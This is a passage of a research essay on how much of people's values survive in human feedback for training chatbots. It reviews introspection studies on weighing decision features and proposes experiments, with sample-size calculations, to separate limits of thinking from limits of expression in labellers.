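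People do better when researchers let them report in other ways, such as picking out their own decision rule from a set. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a test of 32 British family doctors. According to Newell and Shanks, the doctors had made prescribing decisions about 130 invented patients and rated the importance of 13 facts about them. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, one of them their own, showing weights fitted to doctors' decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. They included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the charts showed the weights doctors had stated, the figure was 50%, so they recognised the rule they had acted on about as well as the one they had described.

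In another study, by Lagnado and colleagues, people made predictions and, immediately after each one, rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings closely matched their fitted weights. In a third study, interviewers asked 19 flight instructors to describe how they judged. For 12 of them, the description predicted their judgements better than the regression did.

These studies suggest that judges know more than they can express by dividing up 100 points, much as labellers think more than they can express with two buttons. But people's reports may still be incomplete. Reilly and Doherty, who introduced the recognition test, found that fitted weights predicted new judgements better than stated weights for nearly every participant. Newell and Shanks attribute part of this difference to noise in the stated weights, but they don't claim that noise explains all of it.

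### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of ordinary people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that everyone weighs all the features of each option and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts, in which a person goes by a single feature, counts every feature they care about equally, or notes only which option is better on each feature, not by how much. Combining these gave six possible methods, including full weighing.

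The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States for each of three studies, and kept 237, 251 and 235 after excluding those who seemed inattentive or confused. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine features of each. Two studies used imaginary rental homes, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, described by users' ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

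To estimate the weights, Morris and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which listed features make up each option's score:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau\sum_k w_k(a_k-b_k)}}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two options' ratings on feature $k$, $w_k$ is the weight on that feature, from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ is how consistently the person follows their weights. The researchers fitted this separately for each of the six methods, then averaged the weights, counting methods more heavily if they better explained the person's choices. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers, they recovered the choosers' weights almost exactly. Only 40% of the real participants used full weighing.

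Participants then reported their own weights. They rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the features they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also said which way each feature had counted and rated how well a description of each shortcut fitted them.

The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one feature, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate about their method. The share who correctly identified which shortcuts they had used was 35% and 36% for homes and 47% for films, while guessing would give about 17%.

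Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. Each observer saw all 100 choices of one earlier participant, and earned more for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the original participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore knew something about their choices that a paid observer couldn't work out from watching them. That knowledge would be useful to a developer whether it came from direct awareness of how they decided or from ordinary knowledge about themselves, such as remembering that they have always hated small flats.

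Specialists hadn't expected people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. But on average, the scientists predicted that 36% of people would name their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

To compare these results with the capacities in Cao's chain, one can turn a correlation $r$ into bits. If the stated and fitted weights together followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the information one gives about the other would be

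$$I=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$$

| Who described the weights | Average correlation | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, homes (same pairs for everyone) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Participants, homes (new pairs for each person) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Participants, films | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Observers, homes | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Observers, films | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Decision scientists' prediction, homes | 0.44 | 0.16 |

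These estimates in bits are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the weights follow a bell curve, and they don't. Someone who decides by one feature has a weight of 1 or −1 on it and 0 on the other eight. If they report this perfectly, the correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinite information. But naming one feature out of nine conveys at most $\log_2 9$, or 3.2 bits, plus one more bit for whether they want more or less of it. A correlation also ignores exaggeration, so a person who doubled all their weights when reporting them would still get a correlation of 1. Morris and colleagues used a different measure and found that people's reports contained between 72% and 81% of the information about their fitted weights.

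Even so, the results count against the idea that people's everyday values are mostly tacit. Given a suitable form, participants could state most of the values they had acted on. If the same is true of people who label chatbot answers, their clicks leave out values mainly because they have only two buttons, and a better form would capture much of what is missing.

The numbers could be too low or too high. Morris and colleagues consider them lower bounds, since any mistake in modelling the choices makes people look less accurate. But they also excluded participants who gave incoherent answers about which way the features counted, which probably removed some of the worst reporters. In total, they excluded 16% to 22% of each group.

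The gap is also not a pure measure of lost expression, because Morris and colleagues used the choices as the standard, so any report that differed from them counted as wrong. A tenant might care about traffic but keep forgetting to look at that row of the table. If he later says that traffic matters to him, he counts as misreporting, even though his report is closer to his values than his choices were. His error was in his thinking, and the report would have helped to correct it.

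The opposite case, in which people can't report something that influences their choices, is also ambiguous. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to Newell and Shanks, argue that no observation can distinguish an unconscious influence from one that people simply can't report. They agree that poor measures have weakened the evidence for unconscious influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much remains.

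### When giving reasons changes the answer

Participants in the home and film studies described their weights after choosing, so their descriptions couldn't affect their choices. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) reversed the order. They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university (*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT Press Reader). The ratings of the students who wrote about their subject had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.11 for the students who wrote about the jams.

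In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who analyse their reasons focus on unsuitable criteria, while people who rate every feature come to see the options as more alike.

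Experts are an odd standard for taste, because a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. The MIT Press Reader article adds that students' ratings closely matched the reasons they wrote. It also notes that most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when they may have begun to confuse the jams. The students who gave their reasons after each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of them.

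The jam study is therefore better evidence that giving reasons changes people's preferences than that it makes them worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude isn't necessarily a worse one, and might even be better informed. They expect harm in some cases because they assume people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. Anyone who believes thinking is the main limit on preference data would dispute that assumption.

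Either way, the change is a problem for a developer. If a labeller has to explain herself before she chooses, she may write that answer A is clearer because clarity is easy to name, then click "A" to be consistent. Her reason and her click would match, but only because she had to give the reason first. Cao's chain assumes that a person reaches a judgement before expressing it, but here she would reach it partly by expressing it. Recording the click first would keep her explanation from affecting that choice, though the reasons she gives for one comparison could still influence her choice in the next.

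### From tables of features to chatbot answers

Reporting was easier in the home and film studies than it would be for someone judging chatbot answers. In those studies, a table named nine features, and the form then asked about the same nine. A chatbot's answer comes without such a list, so someone put off by a condescending answer would have to identify the condescension before she could say how much it mattered. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of features that aren't listed for them.

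Answers can also differ in far more than nine ways, which makes the comparison difficult to run. Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices from each person to estimate nine weights, so a labeller who compares 20 pairs of answers provides far too little data to estimate dozens. Researchers could pool data from many labellers, but the weights would then describe the group, and researchers could not check any individual's report against them.

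The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses came closer to a usable test, because each made hundreds of judgements and then explained their standards. Rater C gave nearly every response a 2 for clarity about limits, which fits the rule this rater stated for that criterion. Checking whether the few other scores also followed the rule would be a stricter test.

Labellers can also give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, as they did when Wu secretly swapped the replies. This is compatible with the results for homes and films, because Wu asked about one choice between two unfamiliar texts, while Morris and colleagues asked what people had cared about over 100 choices. Someone can know their general priorities well and still be unable to explain a particular choice. If so, developers would learn more by asking labellers what they look for in an answer than by asking them to explain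 each choice. The success of general questions in the GATE interviews fits this explanation.

Some influences on a labeller's choices are biases rather than values. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially blind to influences that come from the mechanics of judging, such as the order in which they see things. Labellers probably won't report a habit of preferring longer answers, and a developer wouldn't want to train on that habit. Still, leaving it out would lower the measured match between their reports and their choices. Suppose a labeller's choices give weights of 0.6 to accuracy, 0.4 to clarity, 0.2 to warmth and 0.5 to length. She reports the first three exactly and gives length a zero. The correlation is 1 across the three values, but falls to 0.38 when length is included. A researcher might conclude that she couldn't express her values, even though she expressed all of them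 and left out only a bias.

Moral questions also give people a motive to misreport. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may not want to admit that something so trivial affected whether they helped. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that in social choices people may avoid noticing their own biases, or notice them and keep quiet.

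A labeller might say that honesty matters most to her and still tend to click on the reply that flatters her. If a developer wants to learn the values she acts on, she has misreported them, but if the developer wants her considered judgement, her statement may be accurate and her clicks mistaken. The gap between them is the same size either way, so the developer can't use it to decide whether to correct the statement or the clicks.

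## Experiments that could separate the two limits

A developer can't tell from a gap between what people say they value and what they choose which of the two to correct. To find out where values get lost, a researcher has to improve either thinking or expression, leave the other unchanged and see whether the feedback gets better. Extra time to think should help if thinking is the limit, and a better feedback form should help if expression is. The decisive experiment would test each change separately and then both together. No published study of human labellers seems to have done this. The following design is a proposal that combines parts researchers have already tried.

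### The nearest existing studies

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closest to separating the two limits. In their examples, a car loses one point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Even with these points fixed, people can prefer one short drive to another either because it earned more points or because it shows better decisions. Training a reward model requires assuming that people follow one of these rules, so the researchers tried to make people follow the assumed rule.

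One experiment showed people the quantities they needed to apply the intended rule, another trained them to use it, and a third changed only the wording of the question. The first two brought people's choices close to the rule. Rewording had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained on one task failed to apply one of the rules in a new task, perhaps because the training had tired them.

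Showing people the quantities and training them both count as help with judging, while rewording the question looks like a change to the form. But the researchers tested these in separate experiments, so the results don't show how they would work together. Rewording also changes what people think the question means, so it can alter their judgement as well as their answer.

*AIR* (2025) did combine both kinds of change. It tested six sets of instructions that differed in how detailed the guidelines were, whether annotators had to explain their verdicts, and whether they judged one response or two. The annotators were language models, however, so the results don't measure human limits. Researchers could still test instructions cheaply on language models first, to catch confusing ones before they pay people.

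*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied only how people gave feedback. In virtual reality, some people rated a robot's movements when the system asked them to, and others whenever they wanted to. The feedback people volunteered better reflected how safe they felt. A response format therefore includes when people may answer, as well as what they may answer.

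### Crossing help with format

The proposed experiment would recruit people who face a real decision, such as whether to move a parent into care, and ask them to compare chatbot answers about it. Each person would join one of four groups at random:

| | Two buttons | Wider format |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | Ordinary labelling | Better expression only |
| Help with judging | Better thinking only | Both |

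People given help would get more time, critiques of both answers, and smaller questions that break down the task, such as what happens under each plan if the move goes badly. The wider format could be a graded scale, a text box or an interview. A large study would give each format its own group, since a scale records how strongly someone prefers an answer and a text box can record why. Li and colleagues have tested five-minute interviews, and Metz and colleagues catalogue other formats.

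In Cao's terms, help enlarges $\mathcal F_{\text{cog}}$, the set of ways a person can reach a judgement, and a wider format enlarges $\mathcal F_{\text{art}}$, the set of ways they can report it. Cao recommends that anyone who applies the theory state what these sets contain in each context. Using the four groups would meet that recommendation, but an experiment measures how much information people actually pass on, which may be less than the most they could.

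A week later, everyone would judge new pairs of answers under the same conditions, with an evening to decide, the relevant facts, the best case for each answer and a chance to change their minds. These verdicts would count as their considered judgements. A learning system given only a person's earlier feedback would then predict that person's considered judgements.

Li and colleagues scored their interviews in a similar way, but people judged the test cases straight after the interview, so the experiment could miss anything they would have noticed only after longer thought. The week's delay is meant to give people time to notice those things. The considered judgements have to come last so that the deliberation can't influence the earlier feedback.

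The test also has to use new answers. If the learner only had to identify which of the two original answers a person preferred, one accurate click would be enough and a wider format would add nothing.

Help and longer forms both take time. Li and colleagues weigh each method's burden on the person against how closely the learner's predictions match that person's choices, and they compare methods at a fixed burden. The new experiment should report results per answer, to help show whether thinking or expression is the limit, and per minute, to help a developer decide what to pay for.

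### What each view predicts

| If this view is right | Help with judging, two buttons | Wider format, no help | Considered judgements a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the limit | Large improvement | Little improvement | Similar in all four groups |
| Expression is the limit | Little improvement | Large improvement | Similar in all four groups |
| Both stages lose a lot | Some improvement | Some improvement | Similar in all four groups |
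| Values form in answering | Depends on how closely the test resembles the earlier task | Depends on how closely the test resembles the earlier task | Differ according to the help or form people had earlier |

The earlier example, in which thinking fails 20% of the time and expression 5%, shows how large the improvements could be. The table gives the bits of information in one label and how often the label is right, both for this example and with the two rates swapped.

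| | Ordinary labelling | Perfect expression | Perfect thinking | Both perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking fails 20%, expression 5% | 0.22 (77%) | 0.28 (80%) | 0.71 (95%) | 1 (100%) |
| Thinking fails 5%, expression 20% | 0.22 (77%) | 0.71 (95%) | 0.28 (80%) | 1 (100%) |
| Strict minimum, capacities 0.28 and 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1 |

The first two rows start out identical but differ as soon as the experimenter fixes either stage.

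The last row assumes that a label always carries as much information as the smaller capacity allows, so relaxing the looser limit gains nothing. Cao proves only that a label can't carry more than this. A small gain from better expression therefore wouldn't contradict the theorem, but it would count against the advice to fix only the tighter limit. In the first row, perfect expression adds only 0.06 bits, but that increases the label's information by a quarter. If a better form is cheap, it may be worth having even when thinking is the tighter limit.

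The two-error model also predicts how the group with both treatments should do. If $q$ is the share of correct labels in a group, then

$$2q_{\text{both}}-1=\frac{(2q_{\text{help}}-1)(2q_{\text{format}}-1)}{2q_{\text{neither}}-1}$$

In the first row this gives 0.90 × 0.60 / 0.54 = 1, or 100% correct. If the results clearly differed from the prediction, then either the treatments affected each other or thinking and expression don't fail independently.

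Real help won't make anyone's thinking perfect. If it cut thinking errors from 20% to 12%, the labels would be right 84% of the time, not the 95% that perfect thinking would give. If help made no difference, the help might have been bad. The experimenters should therefore plant a few important points in the answers, such as the risk to the father's tenancy, and check afterwards whether people with help noticed them more often than people without it.

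Help comes out ahead in these figures partly because the target is a single yes-or-no question. Suppose instead that a decision involves several separate yes-or-no concerns, and people reach the wrong answer on each 20% of the time. One click conveys at most 1 bit, even after perfect thinking. A written answer that accurately reports people's unaided thinking on four concerns conveys 4 × 0.28, or about 1.1 bits. So with four or more concerns, the written answer conveys more than the click. The experiment should include both simple and complicated decisions and report their results separately.

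### How many labels it would take

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If labels are independent, and right with probability $p_1$ in one group and $p_2$ in another, the number of labels each group needs is about

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 77% to 80% takes about 2,900 labels per group, while detecting a rise from 77% to 95% takes about 55. A small study could therefore detect the large effect of fixing the tighter limit and miss the small effect of fixing the looser one. Researchers might then conclude that the looser limit didn't matter.

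*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) describes an attempt to measure whether critiques made people more accurate at comparing answers. Critiques written by people helped significantly, but critiques written by a model produced small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this line of work because they needed much more labelling to show an effect.

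They also treated the combined verdict of five unaided people as the truth. That standard misses any mistake most of the five share, and it penalises a person whose critique points out something the five overlooked. This is another reason to score people against considered judgements.

Labels from one person are also not independent. Two of the sources of error that Chew and colleagues describe, the item and the annotator's lasting tendencies, make labels correlated. If each person gives $m$ labels and any two have correlation $\rho$, the study needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many labels. With 20 labels per person and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.95 times as many, or about 5,700 labels from 290 people in each group. The researchers would also need many pairs of answers, or their results might hold only for the few pairs they chose.

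Existing experiments are much smaller. Li and colleagues had 20 to 30 people for most combinations of method and subject. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from human feedback and found that pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants were common and larger studies were rarer.

Testing the prediction for the group with both treatments is even harder, because the test combines the errors of all four groups. If that group reached 97% instead of the predicted 100%, detecting the difference would take about 10,000 independent labels per group. Detecting a 10-point shortfall would take about 940 per group.

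### When one treatment does the work of both

A text box can improve thinking as well as expression. The woman might start to write that answer A is clearer, wonder what A leaves out, and only then remember the tenancy. If her feedback improved, a researcher might conclude that the box had let her express something she already had in mind, when she had only thought of it while writing.

Suppose writing removes all expression errors and also halves thinking errors, from 20% to 10%. The group with the wider format would then be right 90% of the time, up from 77%. A researcher who attributed the whole rise to better expression would greatly overestimate its effect, since better expression alone would have raised accuracy only to 80%.

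A fifth group could show how much of the rise came from thinking. These people would write out their reasons before clicking, but the learner would receive only their clicks. Their clicks would be right 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). The rise from 77% to 86% must come from better thinking, since the learner didn't receive the text. The remaining rise, from 86% to 90%, comes from giving the learner the text.

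Researchers could also use timing to keep the treatments apart. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants at a university received an AI-drafted comment only after they had finished grading a student's work, so the draft could help them explain the grade but not influence it. Likewise, labellers could record a verdict first and get help with wording afterwards. If they wanted to change their verdict after writing, researchers would keep both versions. They would then compare how often labellers changed their verdicts after writing with how often they did so after an unrelated task of the same length.

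Help with judging can also bring in the helper's values. A critique that stresses safety may lead a person towards the cautious answer whatever they would have concluded on their own. Even a critic with no such leaning can influence judgments if it only looks for faults. In a part of the critique study where people wrote critiques themselves, help from a model led them to find faults in more answers and give lower scores on a seven-point scale. The lower scores may well have been justified, but a list of faults alone doesn't help a person see an answer's strengths.

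Experimenters could measure the helper's influence by giving everyone the same facts but assigning some people a helper that leans towards caution and others one that leans towards independence. If people's considered judgements still differed by helper a week later, the help would have changed the values that the feedback was meant to measure, as well as the feedback itself. Someone who thinks people form values in answering would expect this result.

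With written feedback, researchers can also check how much of the helper's wording people keep. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* uses a score called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest run of words that appear in the same order in two texts, with gaps allowed. If a 10-word draft and a 15-word final comment share six such words, the comment keeps 60% of the draft, and the draft accounts for 40% of the comment. The score combines the two shares:

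$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{0.6+0.4}=0.48$$

A high score suggests influence but doesn't prove it. A person may accept a draft because it says exactly what they think, or reverse its meaning by adding "not". A low score doesn't rule out influence either, since people can put a helper's opinion in their own words.

People may also answer differently because they know they are training a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. All the groups should therefore get the same explanation of how the researchers will use their answers.

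### A learner that can use the answer

A wider feedback format can fail because the system can't learn from what people tell it. Metz and colleagues distinguish how well feedback lets people express themselves from how well a system can learn from it. If the system handles text badly, a text box will seem useless however well people write.

Graded scales carry a similar risk. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that many major open-source projects collect graded comparisons, then reduce them to two or three categories before training a reward model. A researcher who did this would train the learner on almost the same data whether people had used a scale or two buttons, and might wrongly conclude that people had nothing more to express.

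The experiment therefore needs a separate test of the learner. The researchers could write feedback that states a set of preferences plainly, then check whether the learner can predict choices that follow from those preferences. If it can't, a poor result for the text box isn't evidence against a limit of expression. The researchers could also ask human readers to make the same predictions. If the readers did much better than the learner, people would have expressed more than the learner picked up.

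### Values the experimenter assigns

Considered judgements are only a substitute for what people want, because people may still be mistaken after an evening's thought. Experimental economists avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves. To study a market, they might give a buyer a card promising that the experimenter will pay her eight dollars for any token she buys. If she buys one for five dollars, she makes three. She wants money and has no other reason to want a token, so the researcher knows that a token is worth eight dollars to her. The economist Vernon Smith set out the theory behind this method, called induced values, in the 1970s. For the method to work, the payment has to depend on people's choices and matter more to them than boredom or a wish to please the experimenter.

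In a version for preference data, each participant would receive a random weight of 0, 1, 2 or 3 for each of five features, such as courtesy or warnings about irreversible steps. Identifying one of the $4^5$, or 1,024, possible sets of weights takes 10 bits. Participants would give feedback to a learner, which would then choose answers to new questions. Participants would earn more if the learner's choices scored well on their weights.

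The experimenter would know the value target exactly and could also ask participants to add up the points for each answer. A participant who clicked on the worse answer made an error of thinking if they did so because they had missed a warning when adding up, and an error of expression if they had added up correctly. Adding up the points would help participants choose, so the experimenter should ask for totals only after the click.

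Ghosal and colleagues did something like this on a small scale. Each of their seven users gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five sets of assigned rewards. The researchers used four of the sets to estimate how reliable each person was, then used that estimate to interpret the person's feedback about the fifth. They wanted to improve the learner, not to separate thinking from expression. They say the method assumes one can "incept" a reward into somebody's head, and warn that this may be difficult in some settings.

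Assigned values are also unusually easy to think about and express. A person with a card doesn't have to discover what they care about, and could convey all 10 bits by copying the card into a text box. The experimenter could use such a copy to test the learner, but would have to forbid copying in the main experiment. Even without copying, the results probably understate how much people lose at each stage when the values are their own.

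One improvement would be to teach the weights through examples. Participants would see many answers with the points each had earned, but never the weights, until they could reliably pick the better of two answers. They might then recognise a good answer without being able to say what made it good, much like the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. A researcher could compare them with people who had learned the same weights from a card, after checking that both groups judged equally well. Any remaining difference in their written feedback would show how much harder values are to express when people have never put them into words.

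Even so, points don't frighten anyone or make them feel guilty. A woman deciding about her own father may avoid thinking about what could go wrong, while a participant earning points would just add up the warnings. Induced values are better for testing how well people notice, calculate and report than for testing how well they know themselves.

### How accuracy grows with more answers

The experiment could also track how the learner's accuracy changes as each person gives more answers, because repetition removes errors that vary from one answer to the next and leaves persistent ones. In the table, people answer the same question repeatedly and the researcher takes the majority answer.

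| | One click | Three clicks | Very many clicks | Very many clicks, perfect thinking | Very many answers, perfect expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking errors persist (20%), expression errors are fresh (5%) | 77% | 79.6% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Expression errors persist (20%), thinking errors are fresh (5%) | 77% | 79.6% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The two limits produce identical curves when people have only two buttons and no help. But measuring the curve in all four groups would show which treatment raises the level at which accuracy stops improving.

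If neither kind of error persists and the form is merely narrow, the learner's accuracy with clicks should keep rising as people compare more and different answers, until it reaches the accuracy that interviews give. A developer could then use either many clicks or a few interviews, whichever cost less. If accuracy with clicks levelled off below accuracy with interviews, more clicks of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

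Help with judging raises the curve's final level if it corrects a persistent misunderstanding. If it only makes people more attentive, the curve reaches the same level sooner. In Xing's model, help that doubled attention would make 25 labels as informative as 100 labels given without it. Xing adds that better questions can't make up for a lack of attention unless they also change how closely people attend. The four groups should therefore get equally well-chosen questions, so that any difference in the curves comes from the help or the form.

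### More than one reading of the same judgement

A more direct approach is to record the same judgement in several ways. A person could click on one of two answers, tell an interviewer which they prefer, and make a choice with real consequences, such as which answer a human adviser will start from in a free consultation. Each record may contain mistakes, but if the mistakes are independent, researchers can use the pattern of agreement to work out how often each record is wrong.

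Let $c_{12}$ be twice the share of cases in which records 1 and 2 agree, minus 1, and define $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ in the same way. If record 1 misreports the judgement at rate $b_1$, then

$$1-2b_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose the click agrees with the real choice 93.2% of the time and with the spoken verdict 86% of the time, and the choice and verdict agree with each other 88.4% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.864, 0.72 and 0.768. The square root of 0.864 × 0.72 / 0.768 is 0.90, so clicks misreport the judgement 5% of the time. If clicks match people's considered judgements 77% of the time, the two-error formula gives 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60 for thinking, so thinking fails 20% of the time. The researcher can therefore recover both rates without improving either stage. Two records wouldn't be enough, because their agreement gives only the combined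 effect of two unknown error rates.

This calculation fails if the same mistake affects every record. A person who always takes "more helpful" to mean "more polite" may give the same wrong answer whether clicking or speaking, and the formula will count that as an error of thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such a person also passes consistency tests, so they recommend interviewing people about how they understood the question. Wording the question differently for each record would also help. The person's judgement must also stay the same throughout, so researchers should collect the records close together and in random order.

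Response times and eye movements can show whether a treatment worked as intended, but they can't replace one of these records because they aren't verdicts. To separate thinking time from writing time, the experimenter could hide the form until the participant presses a key marked "decided". An eye tracker could show whether participants who had help spent longer on the sentence about the tenancy. If they read it and still ignored it, more reading time is unlikely to fix the problem.

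### What platforms could release now

Annotation platforms could make some of this research possible before anyone runs the full experiment. Ghafouri and colleagues list the data researchers need to check whether answers are stable: items repeated in different sessions, the same item reworded, items in random order, and several items about the same value with a record of who answered them. They say widely used datasets mostly lack such data because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

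Even a code number for each annotator can help show how consistent annotators are. In PRISM, one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, people gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of all the pairs of similar exchanges they had rated. But the median annotator did so for 56% of their own pairs. The overall figure understates how inconsistent a typical annotator was, and nobody could have calculated the second figure without code numbers.

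Platforms probably already log other useful data. They could release the original graded answers and comments instead of only the two-way labels, along with the order of the answers, the exact instructions, any clicks that people changed, and records of when the answers appeared and when the person responded. Because comments and detailed timings can identify people, a platform might give researchers supervised access instead of publishing everything.

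Adding repeated comparisons would take little extra work. A platform that collects 100,000 comparisons could show 2% of them to the same people again some days later. These 2,000 repeats would be enough to estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often people make the same choice both times. Chew and colleagues' method also depends on such repeats to measure errors that vary from one occasion to the next.

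To learn more when it introduces a new comment box or time limit, a company could keep the old version for a randomly chosen half of its annotators for a week and release both sets of answers. To compare those answers with considered judgements, it would also have to invite a few hundred annotators back and pay them to spend an evening on a few comparisons they had once made in a minute.
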